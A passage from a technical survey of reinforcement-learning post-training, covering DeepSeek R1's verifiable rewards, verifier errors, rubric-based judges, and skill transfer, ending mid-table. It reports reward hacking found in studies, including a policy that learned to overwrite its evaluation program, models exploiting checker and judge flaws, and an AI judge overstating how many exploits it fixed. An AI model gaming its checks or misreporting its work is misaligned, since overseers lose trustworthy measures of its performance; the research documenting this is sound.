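On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem 64 times and only its most common answer counted. The first version of the paper gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats the lower figure. The responses grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had given the model demonstrations of how to check its own work.

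*DeepSeek-R1* reports avoiding learned rewards for these tasks because policies tend to exploit reward models in long training runs, and because retraining a reward model takes computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek saw such exploitation with a helpfulness reward model, when the reward rose while performance on competitive programming fell. DeepSeek also tried process reward models, but steps in general reasoning were hard to define, automatic step labels could be poor, and human labels didn't scale. It concluded that the policy would inevitably exploit such a model. DeepSeek skipped demonstrations because human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, and imitating them might keep the model from finding better methods.

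Fixed rules also let the policy move much further from its starting point. DeepSeek set the KL penalty's weight to 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. Moving that far would risk over-optimisation with a learned reward model, but an answer key is just as reliable when a solution is written in an unfamiliar style.

R1-Zero still depended on people's work, since its base model had learned from a great deal of human mathematics and code. According to the paper, the pre-training data also included many web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. In DeepSeek's early attempts, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the performance of base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters on AIME problems, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later did improve. This fits the evidence that reinforcement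 learning needs some successes to start from.

The rules also did not penalize unclear reasoning as long as the answer was right. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1. In a test on a smaller model, this reward made the language more consistent but slightly lowered the coding score.

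Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has grown greatly since R1. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training for R1, and more than 170% as many for Beam in late 2026.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can reject a correct response (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Answer checkers mostly produce false negatives, for instance by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. Test suites tend to produce false positives. An automated attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

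Random errors do less harm than one might expect. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 5% of wrong ones. Correct responses then earn 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.85. In general, the difference is:

J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

As long as J is above zero, correct responses still receive higher rewards on average, so the policy should improve, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduces J to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, so the formula doesn't predict every result.

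Checker errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the survey, gave an arithmetic checker a flaw that made it accept wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When the flaw worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, presumably because solving the problems earned more reward.

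This distinction helps settle a dispute between two groups of studies described in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026). In one group, RLVR tolerates verifier errors and any cheating comes from the base model, while in the other, training makes cheating much more common. Gupta and Joshi think most such conflicts can be resolved by asking whether the policy could exploit the error.

Policies also find flaws that nobody planted. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to work out the rule behind labelled examples, but the checker looked only at the labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the label of each example instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of hard puzzles. In another experiment, a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end it did so 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems.

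A verifier that is too strict seems safer than one that is too lenient. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that damage grew 2.3 times as steeply when the verifier was too lenient as when it was too strict. That result comes from 4-billion-parameter models on a single kind of task, but it makes sense, because a policy can learn to seek out undeserved rewards. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) suggests looking for flaws in the verifier before training, by giving it many unusual responses and seeing which ones it accepts.

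### Hard problems and expensive environments

A reward of 1 or 0 is little use on problems the policy almost never solves. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success only 15% of the time. At one success in 1,000 attempts, that falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the computation is wasted. Developers can add easier problems, but they have to keep replacing them as the policy improves.

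Scoring each step would let the policy learn from failed attempts. But *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit flaws in process reward models, which score the steps, without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes using programs instead to check that each step produces the right type of output, such as a number or a list. This reliably catches malformed steps, but it doesn't catch a step that produces the wrong number.

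Building verifiers for new tasks is also a lot of work. DeepSeek wanted tests for 7,655 programming-contest problems whose original tests weren't public. It had a model write programs to generate test inputs, removed tests that correct submissions failed, and kept those that exposed faulty submissions. DeepSeek could do this because contest websites hold many correct and faulty submissions for each problem. A company that wants to automate its bookkeeping probably has no similar collection of correct and faulty work.

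Repairing a weak test suite isn't easy either. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote extra tests to block known exploits, but 61.9% of the new tests failed on the correct patch. An AI judge reported that seven exploitable tasks had been fixed, but only one had.

Some tests take a long time to run, which is why DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1. Leading developers have since invested heavily in such tasks. Lambert estimates that current training uses about a million environments and that large runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks.

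### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A policy can earn the full reward with bad reasoning. R1's science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess was right 13% to 25% of the time. In *FAPO* (2025), another language model reviewed several models' correct answers and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of those answers.

According to *FAPO*, flawed solutions help a model reach right answers early in training, before it can reason soundly throughout. They become less common as training continues, but those that remain still earn the same reward as sound solutions, which reinforces unreliable reasoning.

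How much the reasoning behind an answer matters depends on what people want. An engineer who needs only a number may not care how the model found it, as long as the method also works on new problems. A student who reads the solution does care, and a proof consists entirely of reasoning. Lean can check the reasoning in a formal proof, but someone first has to translate the problem into Lean's language.

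### Assistance and automation

In his conference talk *Jev CEO*, Diogo Almeida (2026), who worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, asks why AI can solve very hard mathematics problems while companies still have people make routine customer-service decisions. He argues that developers trained these models for assistance, where a person takes part and satisfying that person is part of the task, rather than for automation, where the work runs on a server with nobody watching.

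RLHF suits assistance because it rewards what people prefer. But if a reward model penalises visible doubt, the policy learns to give confident answers when it doesn't know. A person chatting with the model may notice the mistake, but unattended software would act on it, for example by paying a refund. Almeida doesn't think reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the solution either, since it aims at correctness alone. He wants models that make calibrated decisions, meaning they are right 90% of the time when they give a 90% probability. Software could then handle the confident cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

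Almeida has a commercial interest in this conclusion. In September 2026 his company, TypeSafe, launched Jev, a product that returns decisions with probabilities. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with its own method for calibrated decisions. The talk preceded the launch and did not describe the method or report any reliability results.

Some evidence supports his diagnosis. RLHF can teach models to flatter users and to defend wrong answers persuasively, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. But InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, so training for approval can make a model more reliable. Developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and some of the resulting agents work for an hour or more on a single task.

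The best reply to Almeida is that unattended work depends less on whether a model is trained for approval, correctness or calibration than on whether anyone can establish the right decision. Suppose a company has 10,000 past refund requests with decisions that its auditors have confirmed. It can have a model state the probability that each refund is due and base the reward on the squared penalty used to score forecasts. This is reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, and it trains calibration directly. Without confirmed decisions, it is hard to see how TypeSafe or anyone else could train or even measure calibration on these cases.

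The result then depends on who judges the cases and what they know. A customer will usually approve of getting the money, while an auditor with the company's rules and the delivery records would approve of the correct decision. A reward model could learn from the auditor's choices.

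## Grading open-ended work with written criteria and model judges

Medical advice, research reports and short stories rarely have a single correct answer to check against. Grading them involves both matters of fact, such as whether a recommended dose is safe, and matters of taste, such as whether an explanation is pleasant to read. For these tasks, developers can use a rubric, a written list of criteria. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and its marks become the reward.

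### From criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from its training data about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (blood that is far too acidic) in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

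The table adapts five of the criteria and applies them to four invented answers. It uses the researchers' weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. Answer A recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends the right dose and gives reasons, but leaves out the calculation. Answer C explains everything well but recommends 500 mEq. Answer D omits only a minor remark.

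| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
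| Advantage under GRPO | | −1.56 | 0 | +0.36 | +1.20 |

An answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For B, this is (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3.9, or 0.67. That is the group's average, so the update doesn't reinforce B, which has the right dose. It does make C more likely, although C's dose is more than three times too high.

C wins because its other merits make up for a dangerous mistake when the scores are added. The third and fifth criteria also cover almost the same point, so C gets credit for it twice. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes both problems in rubrics with equal weights. Equal weights would do even worse here, since C would tie with D. Raising the weight of the correct dose above 1.3 would put B ahead of C, but someone has to decide that the dose matters that much.

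Alternatively, the judge can read the whole list and give one mark from 1 to 10. A sensible judge would mark C down heavily for its dose, but developers can no longer see exactly how each criterion affected the result.

### Who writes the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the criteria, an average of 7.5 per question, usually with a reference answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 of the 5,000 medical conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, which has criteria written by physicians, and tested on another 1,000. For the rubric methods in this table, the judge gave each response a single overall mark.

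| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10, with no help | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning it into criteria added another 4.2. Criteria written without a reference answer did about as well as the reference answer alone. In another test of judge models, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Much of a rubric's value may therefore come from the expert knowledge behind it rather than its format.

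In the main experiment, which trained on other medical questions, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on the unaided judge's marks. GPT-4o-mini also graded that test, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. Training on science questions with rubrics raised the score on GPQA-Diamond by a relative 7%, and a judge's grading habits can't explain that gain because the test is multiple-choice.

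Weights made surprisingly little difference, with a score of 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Cases like the bicarbonate example may be uncommon, or the weights may be too small to correct them.

When given only the instructions, models still write worse criteria than people. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between the two on 1,147 pairs of responses chosen to be hard to judge. One remedy is to keep splitting broad criteria into narrower ones. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that this raised the training reward of a small Qwen model by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubrics. A higher training reward is weak evidence of a better model, but the trained models also improved on two outside tests, including the hard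 part of HealthBench.

Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes criteria that penalise faulty mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### Checklists against reward models

A checklist is a rubric made of yes-or-no questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests whether checklists can replace a reward model for ordinary requests. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had small models write answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into weighted questions.

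The same large model then scored pairs of responses on every question, 25 times each to reduce noise. A program also checked questions that language models are bad at, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, marked the response with the higher weighted score as better, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pairs with DPO.

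The table compares this with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same large judge without a checklist. The first three tests measure how well a model follows explicit requirements. The last two measure general chat quality and correct for style or length.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
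| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist improved the judge's results on all five tests, and the checklist-trained model was the only one that never did worse than the starting model. But Skywork did better on both chat tests. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for requests that spell out what the user wants, but a model trained on people's preferences still has an advantage when the user leaves that open.

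Checklists avoid the cost of human labels, but they aren't cheap. Scoring all the pairs took about four days on eight H100 GPUs.

### A judge for fiction

Creative writing is even more open-ended, and it has no reference answer. For *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Alibaba trained a judge, a generative reward model that always compares two responses. For each request, the judge writes its own criteria, criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10.

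The researchers first trained the judge on 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude tended to favour whichever text came first, so they kept a pair of texts only if Claude agreed with the human preference in both orders. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for giving a higher score to the text people had preferred. The researchers call the result a verifiable reward, but the judge learned to match human preferences, so the method is closer to RLHF than that term suggests.

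During training, the writer produced a group of texts for each request, and one was picked at random as the reference. Each text received a reward of +1 if it beat the reference and −1 otherwise. Training skipped groups in which nearly every text won or nearly every text lost, since the reference might just have been unusually bad or good.

Writing-Zero, trained from a base model without demonstrations, raised the score on the researchers' own writing test from 1.23 to 3.84. A model trained with an ordinary scalar reward model scored 2.83. The scalar-trained model was producing partly gibberish, yet it got the highest score on WritingBench, a public test. On average, about 22% of its response was an explanation of how well it had met the request, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero.

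The new judge was less accurate than the scalar model, matching human preferences on 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs in two sets of writing tasks, compared with 64.7% and 62.8%. One possible reason for the better writing is that a narrow win gets the same reward as a huge one, which leaves less to gain from extreme texts. But the researchers changed the training algorithm along with the judge, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

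Human evaluators compared versions of a stronger writing model that had first been trained on demonstrations. They preferred the version trained with the new judge to its starting model in 47 cases, preferred the starting model in 13, and rated 106 as ties. They also preferred the judge-trained version to the scalar-trained one in 28 cases and the scalar-trained one in 18, with 120 ties, but this difference could easily be chance.

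### Whether people agree more about criteria

The evidence is mixed on the usual case for rubrics, which is that graders who disagree about a whole answer can agree about its parts. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), physicians disagreed about whether a response met a criterion in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They agreed more often than InstructGPT's labelers (77.5% versus 72.6%), but less after correcting for chance. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering "met" at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians reach about 0.36 and InstructGPT's labelers about 0.45.

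Medicine is harder to judge than most chat, so this doesn't show that the criteria reduced agreement. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but real medical uncertainty had no effect. Clarifying the questions might therefore improve agreement more than rewording the criteria.

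Other studies found higher agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of law and finance experts reached 0.59 on a similar chance-corrected scale, and most of the AI judges agreed with the experts about as well. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge model and human annotators reached 0.76 on reasoning problems, where criteria are more factual.

Agreement also varies with the kind of criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges agreed with experts 78% to 84% of the time about whether a research plan addressed its requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time about whether it was clear how to carry out the plan. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement rates of 28% for criteria about critical analysis and 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth.

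Splitting a judgement into separate criteria can reduce agreement between raters. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters marked students' writing and reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine. They agreed more about overall performance, perhaps because differences on single criteria partly cancel out.

Perfect agreement about whether an answer meets each criterion wouldn't settle which criteria belong in the rubric. Two doctors could agree that an answer gives the right dose but no calculation, and still disagree about whether a patient needs the calculation. A rubric makes that choice visible so people can debate it, but the choice is still a preference.

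### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

Models can learn to satisfy the judge without meeting the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit were, in the unanimous view of a panel of three leading models, not met.

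With the weak judge, the share of false credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, treated something implied as stated, or credited a related point instead of the exact one. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might credit an answer for explaining the partial dose when the answer only mentions one.

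A better judge is the obvious remedy, but it costs more to run on every response. Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to tell when to stop training that takes little compute. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

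Another remedy is to make the reward harder to predict. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, and ignores the same ones for every response to a prompt. A policy then can't earn a reward every time with one trick, such as opening with a neat summary to look well organised. If three criteria make the same demand and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight, so a variant removes similar criteria together.

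In science runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 67.5% without dropout, then fell to about 46%. With dropout, it peaked slightly higher and ended near 53%. Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a better model than finishing either run.

One extra criterion can sometimes address a specific trick. In early trials with checklists, models sometimes described the requested text instead of writing it, so the researchers added a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material.

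### Judges with preferences of their own

A judge may also reward things that no criterion mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by giving a 4-billion-parameter model a bonus for a known flaw, such as praising its own answer or using certain words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It began exploiting a flaw sooner when that flaw already tended to appear in good answers. Training on medical rubrics raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

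Model judges tend to favour their own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check. When a response failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it. On HealthBench, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. This matters for training whenever a developer uses one of its models to grade another from the same family.

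Combining several judges reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing this information made self-preference about 8% weaker. Seven of eight judges still showed the bias without the rubric.

Making judges agree with one another doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with human experts. On two other data sets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

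### What the criteria leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues' most troubling result comes from the medical run with the *strong* judge. Leading models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the answers from before training on 78.4% of prompts. They rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

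The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should include, but listing every way it could be misleading or padded is nearly impossible. The evidence is correlational, and AI judges without a rubric have biases too. However, their usual bias is to favour long answers, and the judges without a rubric here penalised them.

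This also weakens the evidence from HealthBench. The trained model's HealthBench score kept improving while its overall quality fell. About three quarters of HealthBench's weight is on criteria that reward content for being present, and a test with criteria similar to those in the training rubric can miss the same problems as the rubric.

A natural fix is to add criteria about what to avoid, but these are hard to write well. Removing the pitfall criteria from Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics didn't change the HealthBench score, perhaps because the model that wrote them couldn't anticipate the policy's actual mistakes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead adds criteria during training by comparing responses, so the rubric can cover faults as they appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric before training.

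OpenAI has a method for training a model to write rubrics that reflect human preferences. The method rewards the model when a judge using its rubrics makes the same choices as a reward model. Such rubrics could include qualities that people value but wouldn't think to list, provided that the reward model has learned them. They could also reproduce the reward model's faults, such as a bias toward long answers, but people can find and remove a bias more easily in written criteria than in a network.

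## Whether training on chat improves other skills, and the reverse

Reward models, verifiers and rubrics all need data or criteria for each task. Skill transfer would reduce that work, because a model that got better at mathematics by learning to chat wouldn't need a separate set of mathematics problems. Researchers have looked for such transfer since InstructGPT.

### Code and French in InstructGPT

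Ouyang and colleagues gave two examples of InstructGPT's behaviour outside its training data. One prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more story requests in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The other prompt contained a short program and asked what a list called C was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT explained in a paragraph what the list stores, though not quite correctly.

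GPT-3 answered the question about the program in roughly half of its attempts, which fits the idea that InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in general rather than gaining a new skill. InstructGPT also became slightly worse at translating from French.

The researchers chose these prompts to show the behaviour and didn't measure how common it was. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

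### Separating the prompts from the reward

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer much more directly by varying the prompts and the reward separately. Most comparisons between RLHF and RLVR change both together, so a difference in the results could come from either.

They drew 5,000 prompts each from competition mathematics, a set of web questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests, such as a question about affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. For the first two, they tried both a verifier and a reward model. Chat requests have no reference answer, so those runs used only the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

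The runs were otherwise nearly identical. Each started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, and used PPO without a KL penalty. The policy generated about 61,000 responses over 60 rounds, which took roughly three hours on eight GPUs. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the base model on 5,000 demonstrations.

In the table, MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test writing short programs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat tests in which a language model compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2 figure is a win rate corrected for response length.

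| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
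| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 14.8 | 62.2 | 49.6 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Imitating chat answers | 46.2 | 2.2 | 64.6 | 51.9 | 2.6 | 12.6 |

Training on chat requests raised MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Chat training also matched verifier training on HumanEval, but scored almost five points lower on MBPP and 2.6 points lower on the harder AIME problems.

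Chat quality depended much more on the training. With a verifier, the AlpacaEval win rate was at most 35% for every set of training prompts. With the reward model, it ranged from 34.3% for mathematics prompts to 61.2% for chat prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model made little difference for mathematics prompts, presumably because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in the qualities a reward model scores. For web questions, the same change raised the win rate by 12.7 points.

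Fine-tuning on chat demonstrations, by contrast, lowered the MATH500 score by 25 points and made the model worse at chat too. Any benefit to mathematics from learning to chat therefore depends heavily on how the model learns. However, Yin and colleagues tried only one public collection of chat demonstrations, and better ones might do less harm.

The pattern also appeared in a base model twice as large, with 8 billion parameters. Chat training raised its MATH500 score from 68.4 to 81.0, while training on mathematics with a verifier raised it to 82.4. On AlpacaEval, chat training raised the score from 14.2 to 63.6, and the mathematics training raised it to 35.6.

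Because a language model judges both chat tests, the researchers repeated part of the evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge. The chat-trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, still well above the 8.9% and 11.4% of the two verifier-trained models. The ranking therefore looks reliable, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge.

### How much of the gain is better skill

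A model can score higher on a programming test because it writes better programs, or only because it now formats them so that the test can run them. The 8-billion-parameter base model scored 32.9 on HumanEval, far below the 58.5 of the smaller model in the same family, though it is unlikely to write worse programs. On MBPP, 239 of its 399 answers contained line breaks or tabs written out as symbols, so they didn't run as Python. Yin and colleagues repaired these answers before scoring, which raised the base model's score from 9.8 to 43.1.

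Scores also varied widely early in training. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.3 on HumanEval after one pass through the mathematics problems with a verifier, and 81.1 after five. The researchers attributed the early scores to how fast each run learned the response format. Learning the format probably also explains much of the 24-point gain in programming, whether from training on chat or on mathematics.

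The chat requests also included programming. Technology and computing made up 24% of them, or about 1,200 prompts, while mathematics and statistics made up only 4.4%.

The mathematics result is better supported. When the researchers sorted the MATH500 errors by type, answers with sound reasoning but wrong formatting fell from 1.8% to 0.8% after chat training, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so most of the 7.6-point gain came from better reasoning. The evidence is weaker for the hardest problems. Across three years of AIME combined, the trained models solved more problems than the base model within 32 attempts. On the 2026 exam alone, however, the base model solved 11 of 30 and the chat-trained model solved 8, a difference that could be due to chance.

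The answers were also short, at most 3,072 tokens each in training, and the models had no separate reasoning stage and never used tools. The researchers ran nearly all the settings only once. Scores for the one they repeated, half mathematics and half chat, varied by up to about two points on most tests.

### Whether almost any reward would do

Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode aspects of correctness. That is plausible for the Skywork model they used, because its developers trained it on comparisons that included mathematics and code, and it ranks correct solutions above wrong ones far more often than chance. But only about 220 of the 5,000 prompts were mathematical, so it could seldom reward correct mathematics directly and would have had to reinforce more general habits, such as working carefully through a problem.

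In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, replacing the correct reward with increasingly poor ones. The table shows the change in the model's MATH-500 (also written MATH500) score.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
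| Nothing; half of all responses got it at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do. The researchers traced part of it to the model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its answers included code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the poor rewards, the share with code rose to roughly 90% or more.

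The shift towards code explains only part of the 21.4-point gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 90% would have raised the score from 49.4% to 57.6%, and even using code in every answer would have raised it to only 60.9%.

A later version of *Spurious Rewards*, from 2026, explains how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. Their effects should cancel out over many responses, but the clipping in GRPO makes what the model already does often more common. Suppose clipping limits the rise or fall of a token's probability to 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 90% would reach its upper limit at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping limits only its fall. A token with a probability of 1% can reach both limits. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes random rewards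 as mainly changing how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

Memorised test questions may also contribute. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contaminated training data makes results on Qwen2.5 unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for shortcuts to memorised answers, but it treats questions that the model gets right only after training as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to show. Shao and colleagues' own results give this explanation some support. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

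Some of the gain may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, report a lower score for the base model than it can reach with ordinary prompting. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes improved its performance.

Random rewards nearly always failed to improve other model families. Llama and OLMo models barely changed or got worse with them, and OLMo improved substantially only when the rewards were based on correct answers.

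Yin and colleagues didn't test a random reward, so they can't rule out that almost any reward would have improved Qwen3's mathematics. Several of their results suggest this. Very different prompts and rewards led to similar MATH500 scores, and two smaller reward models did as well as the large one. With 1,000 chat prompts and a quarter of the training, the model scored 76.4, achieving more than half of the full gain. The same explanation can't apply to the chat results, because they depended strongly on what the reward measured.

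### The Llama runs

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues repeat four of the runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Random rewards rarely help Llama models, so a large gain in mathematics in these runs would be good evidence that the model learns something from the reward model.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
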